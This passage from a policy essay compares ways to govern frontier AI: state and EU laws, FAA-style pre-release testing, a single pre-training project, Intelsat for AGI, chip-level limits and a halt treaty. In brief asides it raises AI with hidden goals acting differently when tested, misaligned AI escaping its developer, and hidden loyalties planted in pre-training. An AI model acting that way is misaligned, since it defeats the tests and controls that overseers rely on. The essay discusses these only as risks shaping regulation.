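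The levy would probably be the easiest to design, because nobody would have to judge how dangerous a particular model is. The four companies in the earlier example spend $42.4 billion a year on development. A levy of 1 percent would raise $424 million, enough to pay about 2,000 engineers $200,000 each.

The limit on training and the shared brake are much harder. They also matter most if the main danger is a misaligned AI, which could escape from a company that never meant to release it.

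### The law as it stands

Three US states have laws aimed at frontier developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, puts most of its duties on companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations and earn over $500 million a year. They have to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The plan has to cover models that the company uses only internally. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. But each company writes its own plan, so a company can set low standards and still comply.

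New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires large developers to report incidents within 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028, it will require large developers to have an independent audit every year. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes this requirement as a first for a state law.

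In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei classifies all three as transparency laws, and Anthropic supported them. Published plans, incident reports and audits make it harder for a company to hide a problem, but they don't let an official stop a dangerous model.

The European Union's AI Act does provide such a power. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document their models, publish a summary of the training data and adopt a copyright policy. If training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold, the law presumes that the model poses a systemic risk. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the weights.

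The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026. It can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and it can require a company to withdraw a model from the EU market. The rules cover American and Chinese companies that offer models in the EU, but don't stop them from offering the same models elsewhere.

The US government has no comparable power. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that lets companies show national security agencies their best hacking models during a 30-day review. According to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), the review is voluntary and the government can't block a launch. In August, the White House finalized a framework for testing models, but it hadn't published the framework as of September 10, according to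 CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

The six companies that signed a voluntary accord in September have now agreed to hire external auditors by December 31 and to aim for a board-level review by January 31, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish, and Amazon isn't one of the six. Trump called the accord "morally binding," but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, notes that nobody announced a way to enforce it.

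Congress has considered stronger rules. In June, a Republican and a Democrat in the House released a 269-page draft that would require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that the draft would also freeze state laws on AI development for three years, and that House Democrats rejected it within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

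Senate negotiators went further in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that their draft would require companies to design their most advanced models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block a release, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators hadn't published a text and still disagreed about who should test the models. By the end of the month, Congress was at an impasse and Trump still opposed federal legislation.

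This leaves the states with the only binding American rules written for frontier developers. Both drafts in Congress would override state laws, so a weak federal law could leave the country with less regulation than it has now.

### Testing AI like airplanes

In June 2026, Amodei proposed that the government regulate frontier AI roughly as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates airplanes. He had previously favored transparency laws because nobody knew what form the dangers would take. A detailed law might have created useless paperwork while missing the real risks. He thinks the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview showed that this caution about regulation was no longer appropriate.

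Under his proposal, an outside body would test every model trained with more than a certain amount of computation for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. If the tests revealed an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse the model's release. It could use this power only for those four dangers, and there would be protections against political favoritism. A government agency could run the tests, or the government could authorize and inspect private testing organizations. Companies would also have to protect their weights and report incidents promptly.

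Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* reported that these ideas went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering at the time. Three months later, the Senate draft included a power to block releases.

The comparison with airplanes has limits, though. Engineers know a great deal about why wings fail. Unlike a wing, an AI with hidden goals might behave differently during a test, so a pass would be less reassuring. The government also can't undo a release once a developer has published the weights.

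A test before release may also come too late, because a model that can automate AI research or escape human control can be dangerous while only its developer is using it. Amodei later proposed placing outside evaluators inside companies, which would help because they could watch training and internal use. Regulation could depend on them only if a law guaranteed their access and let them report to someone with the power to stop the work. Amodei now wants a law that could block training as well as release.

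### Dividing the powers of a single project

Some designs keep a single project but reduce its power. In Hadshar and Davidson's version, the law would limit the project to pre-training and safety testing, and more than five private companies would build on its models. The project would have no Western competitor to race in pre-training, and it couldn't use profits from selling AI services to lobby politicians.

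The project would still have a lot of power. To build and test each new model, it would need AIs that can do AI research, and it would have them before anyone else. It isn't clear that a law could stop its leaders from using these AIs for other purposes.

The companies could also race each other in the later stages of training. Moonshot traced some of Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability to the stage in which the model practices tasks for rewards. In this design, the competing companies would run much of that stage, so they would need safety rules too.

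Competition would provide fewer checks than usual because every company would build on the same model. If someone planted a hidden loyalty during pre-training, comparing the companies' products might not reveal it. The AIs would also be more likely to share a flaw, which would make them worse at containing one another.

MacAskill's Intelsat for AGI would instead divide power between governments. The United States would hold 52 percent of the votes, and the eight other founding members would hold 15 percent between them. Major decisions, including what goals to give the AI and when to deploy it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of six of the nine founders. The United States could block any major decision, since everyone else together would have only 48 percent. To get one approved, it would need nearly all the other founders' votes or support from countries that joined later.

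These rules may have a loophole. Companies could buy some of the remaining shares but would get no votes. If they bought all 23 percent on offer and only countries' votes counted toward the total, the United States would hold 52 votes out of 77, slightly more than two thirds. The consent of the other founders would then be the only check on the United States.

The design adds physical checks in case the United States tries to take over. Half the data centers would be in other member countries, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. The project would encrypt the model's weights and divide them among the founders, and two thirds of the founders would have to agree to decrypt them. These checks would be most useful before a takeover began, because the project has to decrypt a model to run it, and American soldiers who seized a working data center might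 find a usable copy.

Forethought lists regulated private companies as one of the main alternatives to an international project. MacAskill expects the project to have better security and more time to deal with misalignment, because it would face less competition. He expects regulated companies to be more innovative and less likely to concentrate power. He tentatively prefers the project. Its treaty would be temporary, and governments would have to agree on a permanent arrangement within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. By then, the country with 52 percent of the votes might see little reason to accept a smaller share.

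### Several companies with owners around the world

In Bostrom's model with several companies, none would have a monopoly. They would compete under government safety rules and sell their shares worldwide. A single foreign country, even a rival such as China, might own up to 20 percent of a company. The US government would promise not to nationalize the companies, which could also put data centers in several countries to make seizure harder.

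Shared ownership of AI companies could serve some of the purposes of a treaty. If a Chinese state fund owned part of an American AI company, China would gain from the company's success and might be less willing to join a dangerous race. A president who tried to seize the company would also face opposition from powerful shareholders at home and abroad.

Bostrom argues that regulated competition would be fairer to the rest of the world than an American national project. Even if every American had an equal stake in such a project, about 96 percent of the world's people would have none. Stock ownership today is also extremely unequal, but slightly less so. He puts its Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything, at perhaps 0.90 to 0.92, compared with about 0.96 for the national project.

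Owning shares doesn't always bring control. Bostrom gives an example with three kinds of shares, which carry 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. If a company's founders held 1 percent of the shares, all of the 1,000-vote kind, and everyone else held one-vote shares, the founders would have 91 percent of the votes. Bostrom would prefer to spread votes widely as well as shares, but investors can't count on founders to agree.

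Competition would also limit what any one company could prevent, because if one refuses to sell a harmful product, another can sell it instead. Bostrom counts this as a reason to have only one company or very few. A rule that binds all of them would deal with the problem without a merger. He leaves the details of such rules to governments, so his model mainly addresses who should own the developers. Minimum safety standards, release decisions and a way to slow or stop development would still have to come from elsewhere.

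### Limits built into chips

Governments can't enforce a limit on training unless they can tell whether developers are obeying it. One proposal, called hardware-enabled guarantees, is to build the limit into AI chips. A secure processor in or next to each chip would check how people were using the chip. For instance, it could detect that thousands of chips were working together on one training run and stop the run at an agreed size. A sealed case would disable the chip if anyone tampered with it. Other countries could then trust that a developer was obeying the limit without seeing how its model worked.

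Bostrom mentions a system in which several parties hold keys and a minimum number of them must agree to disable important AI hardware. If any one of five governments could disable the hardware alone, it could blackmail the other four. If all five had to agree, a government that was cheating could protect itself by refusing. Requiring three of the five avoids both problems unless two others side with the offender.

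Tamper-resistant chips of this kind weren't ready in November 2025, when Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta published their proposal for a treaty to halt the development of superintelligence. The treaty would therefore start with inspectors who have constant physical access to the chips. The four are colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and believe nobody yet knows how to align superintelligence.

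The treaty would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ calculations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. Training Grok-3 took over a hundred times the upper limit, so the ban would end frontier training. People could keep using existing models.

No one would be allowed to keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored buildings. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performed 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second, a small group could secretly pass the lower threshold in about a week, but would need two years to reach the upper one.

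Better training methods would let such a group do more with the same chips, so the treaty would also ban research that leads toward superintelligence. This ban is the treaty's most intrusive part. Governments can count chips and monitor a building's electricity use, but a researcher can work out a better algorithm on paper.

The United States and China would lead the treaty through a council initially made up of only those two countries. Scher and colleagues accept that the treaty would give up useful AI and the American lead, that it could create some opportunities for authoritarian rule, and that the political will for it doesn't exist. There has been some public pressure since. In October 2026, *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) described the launch of Team Human, a movement that demands an international agreement to slow AI down.

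### Whether strict rules are centralization under another name

Scher has argued that rules strict enough to work would amount to centralization, because one central process would decide who may train which models, when and how. Hadshar and Davidson use "centralization" only for a single project, because they mainly fear that one body will have sole control of an extremely powerful technology.

The designs give different answers to the two questions behind this dispute:

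| Arrangement | Who may train the most capable models | Who can stop them |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation-style testing | Several developers | A regulator, but only at release |
| Bostrom's model with several companies | Several companies | The government of the country where each is based |
| Project that only pre-trains | One project, though companies adapt its models | Whoever supervises the project |
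| Intelsat for AGI | One project | The member governments |
| Halt treaty | Nobody | A council led by the United States and China |

If the danger is a misaligned AI, the most important question is who can stop a risky training run. A strict licensing body could limit five developers together to as few risky runs as a cautious single project would attempt. Scher is right that such a body would be a central authority.

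If the worry is tyranny, who has the AI matters more. A regulator that can only refuse permission doesn't gain an army of AI workers or soldiers by refusing. The companies it regulates can also take it to court, and their staff know enough to tell the public when the regulator is lying.

Even if strict regulation counts as centralization, that isn't an argument for a merger. It suggests that a central decision can provide much of the safety without giving one project all the most capable AI. The halt treaty, for example, would impose the strictest central control of any of these designs, yet no one would own a new frontier model.

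Regulated competition could still turn into centralized control. A regulator that can shut down any developer could demand favors from all of them, such as secret access to their best models. It could also refuse licenses until only one company was left. A law could reduce these risks by giving companies a right of appeal and forbidding the regulator to run frontier models except for tests. Amodei's protections against favoritism address the same problem. A government determined to abuse its powers might ignore these protections, but it would have to take the AI from several companies, whereas with a national project it would already have it.

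### Capture, weak enforcement and rivals abroad

Regulation can also fail because regulators start to serve the companies they are supposed to control. The federal testing framework was an early warning. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that the large companies had read the framework while it was still secret, and that the White House had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Axios expected critics to make a similar accusation about Amodei's plan, that Anthropic was using strict rules to lock in its dominance.

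This doesn't mean the rules are bad. California's main duties apply only to companies that earn over $500 million a year, so most start-ups are exempt. The danger is greater for a new company big enough to compete with the leaders, because it would have to pay for the same tests and audits from much less revenue.

Companies can also gain influence over the rules through their auditors. Under the White House accord, each company hires its own auditor, who may worry about losing a customer. A regulator could avoid this by choosing the auditors and charging the companies for them. But even a public agency can become too dependent on industry. The FAA, which Amodei uses as a model for regulation, let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two of those planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

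A national project would also face regulatory capture. The government would own the developer it was supposed to check, so it would have even more reason to overlook the developer's faults.

Penalties also have to be large enough to deter violations. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025, so New York's maximum fine for a first violation equals about 15 minutes of its spending. Suppose a company could gain $100 million by skipping a safety test and had a 10 percent chance of getting caught. The fine would have to exceed $1 billion for skipping the test to lose money on average. The EU's maximum of 3 percent of revenue would reach $1 billion only for a company with revenue above $33 billion. A power to halt training or block a release is a stronger threat, because a company delayed by a few months can fall behind its competitors.

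The hardest problem for American rules is that they don't bind developers in China. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a pause by the United States alone might last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. They expected the next developer to catch up within a couple of years if China joined the pause but the two countries didn't enforce it elsewhere. A single Western project would face the same limits.

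A country can extend its rules abroad a little by requiring foreign companies to follow them if they want to sell there, as the EU does. This works less well for open-weight models, which people can download from abroad. China's proposed export controls on AI hacking tools could cover some of these models, and the Chinese government can enforce those controls on developers that no American regulator or merged American project could control.
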